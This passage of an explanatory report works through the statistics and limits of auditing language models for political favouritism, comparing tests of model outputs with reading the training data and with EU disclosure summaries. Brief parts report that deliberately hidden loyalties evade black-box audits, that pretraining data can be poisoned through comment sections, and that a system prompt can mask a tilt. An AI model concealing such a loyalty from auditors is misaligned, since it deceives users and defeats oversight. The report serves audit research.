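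To keep false positives to 5%, the auditor should flag only win rates more than 1.96 standard errors from 50%, which means below about 42% or above about 58%. A model with a true win rate of exactly 58% would cross that line only about half the time. For the test to flag a model 80% of the time, the true win rate has to be another 0.84 standard errors away, at about 62%. For *n* questions:

Smallest detectable tilt = (1.96 + 0.84) × 0.5/√*n* = 1.4/√*n*

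*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives a general formula of this kind for comparing language models. The win-rate version and the figures in this table are new calculations, not results from the paper or any audit.

| Tilt (distance from a 50% win rate) | Independent prompts needed |
|---|---|
| 12 points | About 144 |
| 5 points | About 784 |
| 2 points | About 4,900 |
| 1 point | About 19,600 |

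Detecting a tilt half as large takes four times as many prompts. Nobody has measured what win rate the invented country's 2.6-to-one corpus would produce, so an auditor can't know in advance which row of the table applies.

Waight and colleagues tested their retrained models with 144 questions, which was plenty to detect a win rate of almost 80%, about 30 points from even. Their audit of 37 countries had about 134 questions per country. By the same arithmetic, it could reliably detect a tilt of about 12 points in any one country, and an average over all 4,941 questions could reveal one of about 2 points. This limit isn't a flaw in the study, because its conclusion rests on the pattern across countries. But a reader would learn very little about a single country from a win rate of 54%.

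Mistakes by the judge further increase the number of prompts needed. If the judge picks the wrong answer in a random 10% of pairs, a true win rate of 55% looks like 54%, and the auditor needs about 1,225 prompts instead of 784.

### Rewording is not the same as asking more questions

The formula assumes that every prompt provides independent evidence. Auditors often write a few dozen questions and reword each one several times, which is sensible when scores depend on phrasing. But two versions of a question about the finance minister will tend to produce similar results. *GYROval* cites a standard correction from survey sampling, called the design effect:

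Design effect = 1 + ρ(*m* − 1)

Here *m* is the number of versions of each question, and ρ is the correlation between results for versions of the same question. Dividing the number of prompts by the design effect gives the equivalent number of independent prompts.

In an invented example, an audit asks 80 questions in ten versions each, and answers to versions of the same question have a correlation of ρ = 0.5. The design effect is 5.5, so the 800 prompts give about as much information as 145 independent ones. An auditor who treated all 800 as independent might expect to detect a 5-point tilt, but could reliably detect only tilts of about 12 points or more. Adding more versions would barely help, because the effective number of prompts can't exceed 80/0.5, or 160, so the auditor needs new questions to detect much smaller tilts.

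The correction can be large. When Miller applied a similar one to DROP, a reading test that asks several questions about each passage, the standard error tripled. That is equivalent to losing about eight ninths of the questions.

Repeating the same prompt and averaging the results can reduce the smallest detectable tilt only so far, too. In one of Miller's examples, the chance of success on a question is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100%. If that were true of the 144 questions about the government, asking each one ten times would lower the smallest detectable tilt from about 12 points to 7.4. Unlimited repetition would lower it only to 6.7, because the questions would still differ. Lowering the temperature doesn't remove this limit. In Miller's example of a true-or-false test, a temperature of zero triples the variance that repetition can't remove.

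### Not knowing whom a model favours

An auditor who suspects that a model favours the governing party can run a single test, but one who suspects only that it favours somebody has to test many parties, leaders and states. If the auditor runs 100 tests, each with a 5% false-positive rate, a model with no favourites would be falsely flagged five times on average. If the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false flag is 99.4%.

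The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% by the number of tests. Each candidate then has to pass a threshold of 0.05%, or 3.48 standard errors instead of 1.96. Putting that into the formula for a 5-point tilt gives:

*n* = [(3.48 + 0.84) × 0.5/0.05]² ≈ 1,900 prompts per candidate

That is nearly 190,000 prompts altogether. If the auditor used only 784 prompts per candidate, the chance of detecting a 5-point tilt would fall from 80% to about 25%.

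*evalci* (2026), a paper on a software library for comparing models, offers two other corrections. Holm's method gives the same protection as Bonferroni's and is somewhat less strict when several candidates stand out. The Benjamini–Hochberg method limits the expected share of false flags among all flags. Neither helps much if the model favours only one candidate, because both then apply about the same threshold as Bonferroni's to the most striking result. The library corrects for every comparison, not only those the user reports, so an auditor who tests 100 parties and publishes one result still gets a correction for 100 tests.

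It takes less work to screen all the candidates with a loose threshold, then test the few that stand out on fresh questions. However, the screening may miss a candidate with a slight advantage. The search is harder still if the loyalty was deliberately hidden. Lamerton and Roger (2026) found in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* that audits of a model's outputs rarely detected such a loyalty unless the auditors knew whom it served.

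### What averaging can fix

In Feng and colleagues' study, training on partisan news moved RoBERTa's social and economic scores on the Political Compass Test (PCT) by an average of 0.64 and 0.90 points. Debevc and colleagues often got similar shifts of 0.5 to 0.8 points from newer models just by changing the prompt's language. An auditor who tested one model in French and another in Slovenian could therefore mistake the effect of the language for that of a partisan corpus.

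This comparison is rough, because the two studies scored answers differently and RoBERTa is a much smaller model without post-training. A milder slant in a mixed corpus might also shift a score less.

Averaging over many prompt configurations removes much of the noise. Suppose, for illustration, that a model's score varies between configurations with a standard deviation of 1 point. An auditor who compares two models using one random configuration each has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 4 points. With 300 independent configurations per model, as many as Debevc and colleagues sampled for each condition, the auditor has the same chance of detecting a difference of about 0.23 points. A shift as large as the one from partisan news would then be easy to detect.

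The real gain may be smaller, because those 300 configurations covered only 14 languages and so provide far fewer than 300 independent pieces of evidence about the effect of language. Testing both models in the same languages helps, but a language can still affect the two models differently.

Averaging also can't correct a fault that every configuration shares. All 300 use the same 62 statements, so none of them tests loyalty to a party, and a score near the centre is as ambiguous as before.

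The average also applies only to the answer format the auditor used. Debevc and colleagues compared multiple-choice scores with scores from models that wrote an answer first. Ordinary chat moved the economic score 0.65 points to the left and the social score 0.72 points toward the libertarian end, but both shifts could be due to chance. When models reasoned before answering, the differences were 1.91 and 1.54 points. These figures are uncertain because only 12 configurations per model matched exactly. Still, an auditor could know a model's multiple-choice score to within a quarter of a point and be wrong about its score in conversation by more than a point.

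### The missing twin

To say that a corpus tilted a model, an auditor needs to know how the model would have answered without the tilt. The ideal comparison is a model with the same design and post-training, but trained on a corpus without the tilt. No outsider has such a comparison for a commercial model. A win rate of 50% shows only that a model is as favourable as whatever the auditor compared it with.

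In practice, auditors compare a model with its competitors, so they could miss a tilt that the competitors share. *The Hidden Bias* (2025) placed every model it tested in the left-libertarian quadrant of the Political Compass Test, with little variation between them, and suggests that the models may draw on similarly tilted sources. Shared post-training methods could also explain the similarity, but Ceron and colleagues found very similar political stances in separately built corpora, which makes shared sources plausible.

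Suppose articles friendly to the government raise every competitor's win rate by 6 points, compared with a hypothetical model with no tilt, and raise the audited model's by 8. An auditor comparing the models would see a difference of about 2 points. Detecting that difference would take thousands of questions, and the auditor would still underestimate the audited model's 8-point tilt by three quarters. If every model had a 6-point tilt, the comparison would not reveal it, however many questions the auditor asked.

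An unusual competitor can cause the opposite error. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes a multilingual model whose developers filtered Russian state propaganda out of its training data. They argue that Russian law suppresses opposing views on some topics, so ordinary Russian web text over-represents the state's position. An auditor might correctly measure a difference between this model and others, but the choice of reference could determine whether the audit finds that the others favour Russia or that TildeOpen is biased against it.

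Comparing two models also takes more questions. Suppose the auditor calculates how often each model's answers favour the government more in the national language than in English, then tests whether the two win rates differ. Chance affects both rates, so detecting a 5-point difference takes about 1,570 questions per model instead of 784. Miller recommends giving both models the same questions and analysing the difference on each one, which brings the number back to about 784 if the models' results have a correlation of 0.5.

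Adding competitors gives a better idea of the normal range, but there are few independent developers to choose from. *GYROval* warns that when researchers treat 11 to 20 models as a sample, a test with a nominal false-positive rate of 5% can have a real rate of 8% to 12%.

### How often would a flag be right?

Even a well-designed test can produce mostly false alarms if real tilts are rare. Suppose that 20 of 1,000 models (2%) have a 5-point tilt toward a party and the rest have none. These are assumptions for a worked example, since nobody knows the true share. A test with 784 independent prompts has 80% power and a 5% false-positive rate:

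| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tilted | 16 | 4 | 20 |
| Not tilted | 49 | 931 | 980 |
| Total | 65 | 935 | 1,000 |

Only 16 of the 65 flagged models are tilted, about one in four. A clean result is more informative, because only 4 of the 935 unflagged models are tilted, which lowers the chance of a tilt from 2% to about 0.4%.

A clean result is less reassuring when the tilt is small. If the 20 models had a tilt of only 2 points, the same test would catch about 4 of them. About one in 13 flagged models would actually have a tilt, and a clean result would lower the chance of a tilt only from 2% to 1.7%.

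The result also depends heavily on the assumed 2%. If half of all models had a 5-point tilt, 94% of flagged models would actually have one. An auditor can therefore trust a flag more when there was already good reason to suspect that model, such as evidence that its developer used a large archive of state media, than when testing every model on the market.

A second test helps if its errors are independent of the first test's errors. Retesting the 65 flagged models with 784 new questions would leave flags on about 13 tilted models and two or three untilted ones, so about 84% of the remaining flags would be right. But if the false alarms came from a judge that always scores formal prose as praise, new questions would reproduce them, so the auditor should change the judge as well as the questions.

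### Four causes that can look alike

Suppose the audit is right that the model favours the government. The developer may have collected ordinary web text that happened to be mostly sympathetic. Post-training may have rewarded deferential answers. The chatbot's system prompt may tell it to respect national institutions. Or the developer may have deliberately selected documents that favour the government. Any of these could lead to the same favourable answer about the finance minister.

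Waight and colleagues mention a case in which xAI acknowledged that a change to Grok's response software had steered the chatbot toward a particular political topic. The cause was neither web text nor document selection, but somebody who saw only the answers could easily have blamed the training data.

Some comparisons can narrow down the cause:

| Comparison | What a difference suggests | What could mislead the auditor |
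|---|---|---|
| Base model and post-trained model | Post-training added, removed or revealed the favouritism | The base model may have a preference that the test doesn't reveal |
| Same model with and without the system prompt | The prompt contributes to it | Outsiders may be unable to remove the prompt |
| Prompts in the national language and in others | Text in that language contributes to it | The text may come from pretraining or post-training |
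| Sensitive and less sensitive topics | Developers may have restricted particular subjects | Censorship may also have removed those subjects from the web |

*It's the humans, not the data* used the first comparison on seven pairs of open models. It described disputes between two countries, such as one shooting down the other's aircraft, and asked the models which country had acted more justifiably. The base version of Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 showed no clear preference for or against China, but the post-trained version favoured China at odds of about 18 to 1. In six of the seven pairs, post-training moved the model's treatment of China in the direction expected from the developer's home country. With only seven pairs, that count could be due to chance (*p* = 0.125).

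The large change in Qwen suggests, but does not prove, that post-training caused the tilt. The paper acknowledges that post-training might have made the test sensitive to a preference that the base model already had. The test can work very poorly on base models. Mistral's base model gave the two permitted answers a combined probability of only 0.04%, so its choice between them is weak evidence of a preference. The study also could not determine whether developers intended the changes, because training a model to be helpful or cautious can have the side effect of changing how it treats countries.

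In the same study, a system prompt instructing Qwen to answer as neutrally as possible reduced the odds in China's favour from about 22:1 to about 4:1 on the question of who had acted more justifiably. A developer could therefore hide much of a tilt by adding one sentence to the system prompt, and might be able to create a tilt the same way. Auditors can check for this by running an open model without a system prompt, but users of a commercial chatbot usually can't.

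If a developer releases copies of a model from several stages of training, auditors can locate the change more precisely. *Deep and shallow biases in language models* (2026) compared such copies of Olmo 3 7B and found that the bias it measured came from more than one stage. Part of the bias was present after pretraining and changed little afterwards. Another part grew during post-training, and the total share of bias rose from 35.8% after training on example dialogues to 51.5% at the end.

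*Measuring the Assistant's Harmlessness Preferences on the User Turn* (2026) found a clearer break when it studied a non-political bias toward harmless options in two kinds of Olmo model. In the chat version, the bias hardly changed until the stage that uses pairs of better and worse answers, then jumped. The reasoning version went through the same sequence of stages without acquiring the bias. The chat version's pairs were ranked by the assistant's conduct and the reasoning version's by the quality of its reasoning, so the content of the pairs is a more likely cause than the training method. A similar comparison could show whether favouritism toward a party comes from a particular set of examples.

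The evidence is more indirect for models whose developers release no earlier versions. Pan and Xu's comparisons between languages and between topics make it unlikely that general differences in language or technical skill explain all of the Chinese models' extra refusals. ChatGLM's lower refusal rate is weaker evidence that China's AI rules were the cause because, as Pan and Xu point out, the model's academic origins could also explain it.

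None of these comparisons separates deliberate selection from accident. TildeOpen's answers about Russia would have been the same if its developers had kept their filter secret, or if the same pages had gone missing because the websites blocked the crawler.

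## What does reading the training data show that tests cannot?

Reading the training data can show how many articles favoured a government, which newspapers were missing and how many copies of each text the developer included. A test gives only indirect evidence of these things, through the model's answers. But the data doesn't show how strongly a political slant in it will affect those answers, and few developers let outsiders read it.

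### How six datasets lean

Ceron and colleagues chose Olmo 3 7B, Falcon2 11B and Pythia 12B, three models with published training data and no overlap between their datasets. Four of the six datasets came from Olmo 3, because its developers also published the data for midtraining and post-training. The researchers randomly sampled about 500,000 documents from Olmo 3's pretraining data and 200,000 from most of the others. They left out code, mathematics and texts that were not in English.

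Two language models, Qwen 3.5 27B and Gemma 4 31B, then labelled each document as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral. If only one model found a lean, the document got that model's label. If they chose opposite sides, it got Gemma's label.

| Dataset | Left-leaning | Right-leaning | Left-leaning documents per right-leaning one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dolma 3 (Olmo 3 pretraining) | 3.84% | 2.17% | 1.77 |
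| Dolmino 3 (Olmo 3 midtraining) | 3.06% | 1.85% | 1.66 |
| RefinedWeb (Falcon2 pretraining) | 3.13% | 1.38% | 2.27 |
| The Pile (Pythia pretraining) | 4.46% | 1.75% | 2.55 |
| Example dialogues (Olmo 3 post-training) | 2.27% | 0.36% | 6.29 |
| Ranked pairs of answers (Olmo 3 post-training) | 1.88% | 0.42% | 4.47 |

The post-training datasets contained less political text than the pretraining datasets, but their political text leaned further left. Someone who questioned only the finished model could not have found these differences.

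To compare the data with the models' own views, Ceron and colleagues had another model, GPT-5.4 mini, label whether documents supported or opposed eight policies, such as a larger welfare state or stricter limits on migration. They calculated a dataset's stance on each policy as:

Stance = (supporting − opposing) / (supporting + opposing)

In the RefinedWeb sample, 839 documents supported stronger environmental protection and 217 opposed it. The stance is the difference divided by the total, which is 622/1,056, or 0.59. On stricter migration limits, 234 documents were in support and 280 were opposed, so the stance was −0.09.

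The researchers then calculated how closely these stances matched the models' answers to statements from voting advice applications. The correlation was 0.92 between Olmo 3's base model and its pretraining data, 0.88 for Falcon2 and 0.66 for Pythia. After Olmo 3 was trained on example dialogues, its answers had a correlation of 0.96 with the stances in those dialogues. The average over seven pairings of a model and a dataset was 0.88.

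### What the correlations can support

Each of these correlations is based on only eight data points, one per policy. The 95% confidence interval runs from 0.62 to 0.99 for Olmo 3's base model and its pretraining data, and from 0.46 to 0.98 for Falcon2. For Pythia it runs from −0.09 to 0.93, so that correlation is not statistically significant. Ceron and colleagues attribute this to Pythia's many invalid answers.

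The eight policies are also not independent of one another. Four are broadly left-wing and four broadly right-wing, so any left-leaning dataset and any left-leaning model will tend to support the first four and oppose the rest. Suppose a dataset and a model both lean left by 0.4 on every policy, and each also varies by about 0.2 for unrelated reasons. The expected correlation is then:

*r* ≈ 0.4² / (0.4² + 0.2²) = 0.80

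A high correlation may therefore show little more than that the datasets and models both lean left. One match is more specific, since law and order produced the weakest stance in most of the datasets and most of the models. But a correlation doesn't measure how strong a lean is. If every stance in a corpus were twice as strong, its correlation with the model would stay the same.

The pretraining datasets also closely resemble one another, with an average correlation of 0.96. Dolma 3 and the Pile have a correlation of 0.95, so any model that correlates at 0.92 with Dolma 3 must correlate at 0.76 or higher with the Pile, even if its developers never used the Pile. A strong correlation therefore doesn't identify the dataset that produced a model's views, and comparing the datasets won't reveal a tilt they all share.

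*Better Aligned with Survey Respondents or Training Data?* (Xu, T.Y.S.S., et al., 2025) compared eight models with five open corpora on 32 issues from US Supreme Court cases, such as abortion and voting rights. The researchers searched the corpora for keywords linked to each case. For a case about lethal injection, they found 206 documents in Dolma, an earlier version of Olmo's training data. Llama 3 70B rated how strongly each document supported the Court's decision, and the researchers compared the average rating with the models' answers.

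Two Olmo models had correlations of 0.57 and 0.63 with Dolma, their training data. With 32 issues, the 95% interval for the higher figure is roughly 0.36 to 0.80. Both models matched Dolma significantly better than they matched the survey answers of Democrats or Republicans. This is some evidence that the correlation with Dolma is not due only to a shared left lean, which should have made the models match Democrats fairly well too.

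However, GPT-4o also matched Dolma better than it matched either group of voters, and nobody outside OpenAI knows what GPT-4o was trained on. Its training data could resemble Dolma, which would explain the match. The method could also explain it, because a language model, Llama, rated the documents. If Llama's ratings of ambiguous texts tend to reflect its own views, and other models share those views, the models will appear to match the corpus. Llama's ratings had a correlation of 0.68 with human ratings on a sample of 80 documents, which is low enough to allow such an error.

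Ceron and colleagues describe their own results as associative, not causal.

### Searching a corpus and tracing an answer

Reading a random sample of the training data works for detecting a broad left-right lean, but not an allegiance to a party in a small country. Consider the invented country from the first section, where a model was trained on sympathetic articles 60,000 times and critical ones 23,000 times. In a corpus the size of Olmo 3's (3.87 billion documents), a random sample of 500,000 would contain about 11 of these articles, perhaps eight sympathetic and three critical. Even if the corpus were balanced, a sample of 11 articles would be split at least that unevenly 23% of the time.

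An auditor could find nearly all the relevant articles by searching for the party's name, as Xu and colleagues did with legal keywords. The auditor would then need to read only about 40 of these, chosen at random, for an 80% chance of detecting an uneven split. A test of the model's answers might need hundreds or thousands of prompts, because it measures the tilt only through its effect on the model. Searching also lets an auditor match a corpus against known official texts, as Waight and colleagues did with Chinese state media.

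Other tools start from a model's answer. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that finds passages in an Olmo model's answer that also appear word for word in its training data. It searches the data from all stages of training, 3.2 billion documents and 4.6 trillion tokens, in about 4.5 seconds per answer. It is fast because its index sorts every position in the corpus alphabetically by the text that follows, so the program can look up a phrase like a word in a dictionary. The system keeps the longest and most unusual matches and shows up to ten documents for each.

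If a model called the finance minister "a steady hand in turbulent times", an auditor could use OLMoTrace to check whether the phrase appears in a ministry press release in the training data. But Liu and colleagues warn that a matching document did not necessarily cause the answer. The tool also can't trace a favourable opinion that the model expresses in its own words, and the ten documents it shows per match reveal little about the balance of the whole corpus.

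Training data attribution estimates how much each document influenced an answer. The most direct method is to retrain the model without the document, but this takes far too much computation to repeat for millions of documents. Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization*, instead adjust a model slightly toward and away from a text it has written, then measure how well it predicts each training document. They still call finding the most influential data a "fundamental open problem".

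Methods for tracing a model's answer to its training documents often disagree. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (Schoenegger and Roth, 2026) compared 12 of them on seven fine-tuned models. Some used the model's gradients, which show how training on a document would change the model, while others compared texts by the model's internal activity, their meaning or the words they shared. Agreement between these types was low and varied with the task. Two auditors using different but reasonable methods could therefore attribute the same favourable answer to different articles.

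### What a reader of the data can miss

The two classifiers that label the documents make mistakes. Ceron and colleagues tested them on 2,923 news articles that people had labelled. The macro F1 score, which averages performance on left-leaning, right-leaning and neutral articles, was 0.73. The classifiers found 75% of the right-leaning articles but only 59% of the left-leaning ones. They did better on a smaller set of documents from Dolma, where they found 89% of the right-leaning documents and 81% of the left-leaning ones.

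These misses suggest that the datasets lean further left than the ratios show, but false alarms could have the opposite effect. In the Dolma 3 sample, the classifiers labelled about 445,000 documents neutral and 28,456 political. If they had wrongly labelled 4,450 neutral documents as left-leaning, about 1% of the neutral total, the true ratio would be 1.34 instead of 1.77. The published interval of 1.73 to 1.82 accounts only for sampling error, not for mislabelling.

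Ceron and colleagues also checked the datasets' political lean by counting documents from news outlets with a known slant. Left-leaning outlets supplied 80% to 86% of these documents, depending on the dataset. But 74 of the 94 outlets on their list, or 79%, were left-leaning, so the check adds less support for a left lean than it appears to.

The classifiers were built around American politics, which is a more basic problem for detecting allegiance. Their instructions mentioned terms such as "death tax" and "pro-life" and defined left and right by Democratic and Republican views. They would probably label a friendly profile of another country's finance minister as neutral. An auditor would need a classifier designed for the specific party or state.

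Even a well-designed classifier may find nothing wrong with any single document. A report on a new factory and a report on hospital waiting lists can both be accurate and neutral in tone. But a corpus with 1,000 reports on new factories and 50 on waiting lists still gives a flattering picture of the government. To notice this, the auditor has to compare how often the corpus covers each subject, as well as check how each article treats its subject.

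A list of sources can also mislead. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) shows that attackers can get text into pretraining data by posting it in public comment sections. A page from a newspaper critical of the government could therefore carry pro-government propaganda in its comments. Filters may remove such comments before training, so Graf and colleagues developed a way to estimate how much survives. An auditor should examine the text that remains after filtering, not just the list of sources.

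Missing documents are harder still, because an auditor can't find them by searching the corpus. The counts from the invented country show what each kind of evidence adds:

| What the auditor counts | Sympathetic | Critical | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Articles found on the web | 50,000 | 50,000 | 1 to 1 |
| Different articles in the corpus | 45,000 | 20,000 | 2.25 to 1 |
| Articles in training, including repeats | 60,000 | 23,000 | 2.6 to 1 |

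With the corpus alone, an auditor would get only the middle row, which shows an imbalance but not its cause, since the country might have few critical newspapers. An outside archive would supply the first row and show that the corpus kept 90% of the sympathetic articles but only 40% of the critical ones. The auditor would also need the mixture weights and the number of repeats to calculate the last row. Where the state controls the press, the archive would be skewed too, so the auditor would need foreign or exile media for comparison.

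Even an auditor who knew the exact ratio wouldn't know how much it changes the model's answers. An auditor who read only the data could therefore warn of a tilt that no user would notice.

### What developers have to disclose

The European Union's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to publish some information about their training data, using the template in the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025). The rule took effect in August 2025, although models already on the market have until August 2027. Since August 2026, the Commission's AI Office has been able to fine providers up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

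For text, the provider chooses one of three sizes: under 1 billion tokens, 1 billion to 10 trillion, or more than 10 trillion. The middle range is so wide that its largest corpus would be 10,000 times the size of its smallest. The provider also has to:

- name each public dataset that makes up more than 3% of the public data it used
- describe the languages and types of content
- list the top 10% of the internet domains it crawled, ranked by amount of content (smaller companies can list fewer)

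The European Commission states that providers' summaries of training data don't have to disclose the exact mix of sources. For data licensed from rights holders, providers only have to state whether it consists of text, images or another medium.

Many providers have been slow to comply or have given little detail. In January 2026, *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) found no summaries from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta, Mistral or xAI. By early December, *GPAI Training Transparency*, a website run by the AI Accountability Lab, a research group in Dublin, listed 80 summaries and 46 models that appeared to lack one. The site grades each summary from A+ to F for transparency and for usefulness. GPT-6 Astra's summary received C+ for transparency and D+ for usefulness, Claude Fable 5.1's received C and D+, and DeepSeek-V4's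 received D+ for both. The summaries for small open models from the French company Pleias received the highest grades.

The public summaries of training data omit the details an auditor would need most. According to the AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026), no provider had listed the websites it crawled, and most of those that used Common Crawl did not state which version. Disclosure may improve, because the AI Office sent providers its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. California has a similar law, but PYMNTS's *AI Developers Avoid Details in Initial Training Data Disclosures Under California Statute* (2026) reports that the first disclosures from OpenAI and Anthropic contained only general descriptions.

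A complete EU summary could help an auditor discover that several of the invented country's critical newspapers were missing from the crawled data. If the developer had crawled the web itself, the auditor could compare the summary's list of domains with a list of national newspapers. If the developer had used Common Crawl, the template would not require a list of domains, but if the summary named the version, the auditor could look for the newspapers in the public archive. Neither check would reveal that a filter had removed critical blogs or that the developer had included four copies of the ministry reports.

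The table compares what an auditor could learn from each approach. The third column is for an auditor with full access to the training data, and the fourth is for one with a complete summary.

| Kind of tilt | Testing the model | Reading the data | EU summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| General lean to the left or right | Often visible, but not which stage of training caused it | Visible separately for each dataset | Not visible |
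| Slightly more text in favour of one party | Visible only with many questions about that party | Visible by searching for the party and counting | Not visible |
| Extra copies of one side's text | Visible only if they change the answers | Visible if the auditor knows the weights and repeats | Not visible |
| Missing newspapers | Visible only if the auditor knows which facts to ask about | Visible only by comparison with an outside archive | Possibly visible from the list of domains |
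| Official text copied across many websites | Visible if it changes the answers, especially in one language | Visible by matching it with known official texts | Not visible |
| A tilt that all developers' data shares | Not visible by comparing models | Visible only by comparison with an outside archive | Not visible |
| Favouritism caused by a system prompt | Visible, but easy to mistake for an effect of the data | Not visible | Not visible |
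| A tilt in the data that doesn't affect answers | Not visible | Visible, but easy to mistake for a practical problem | Not visible |
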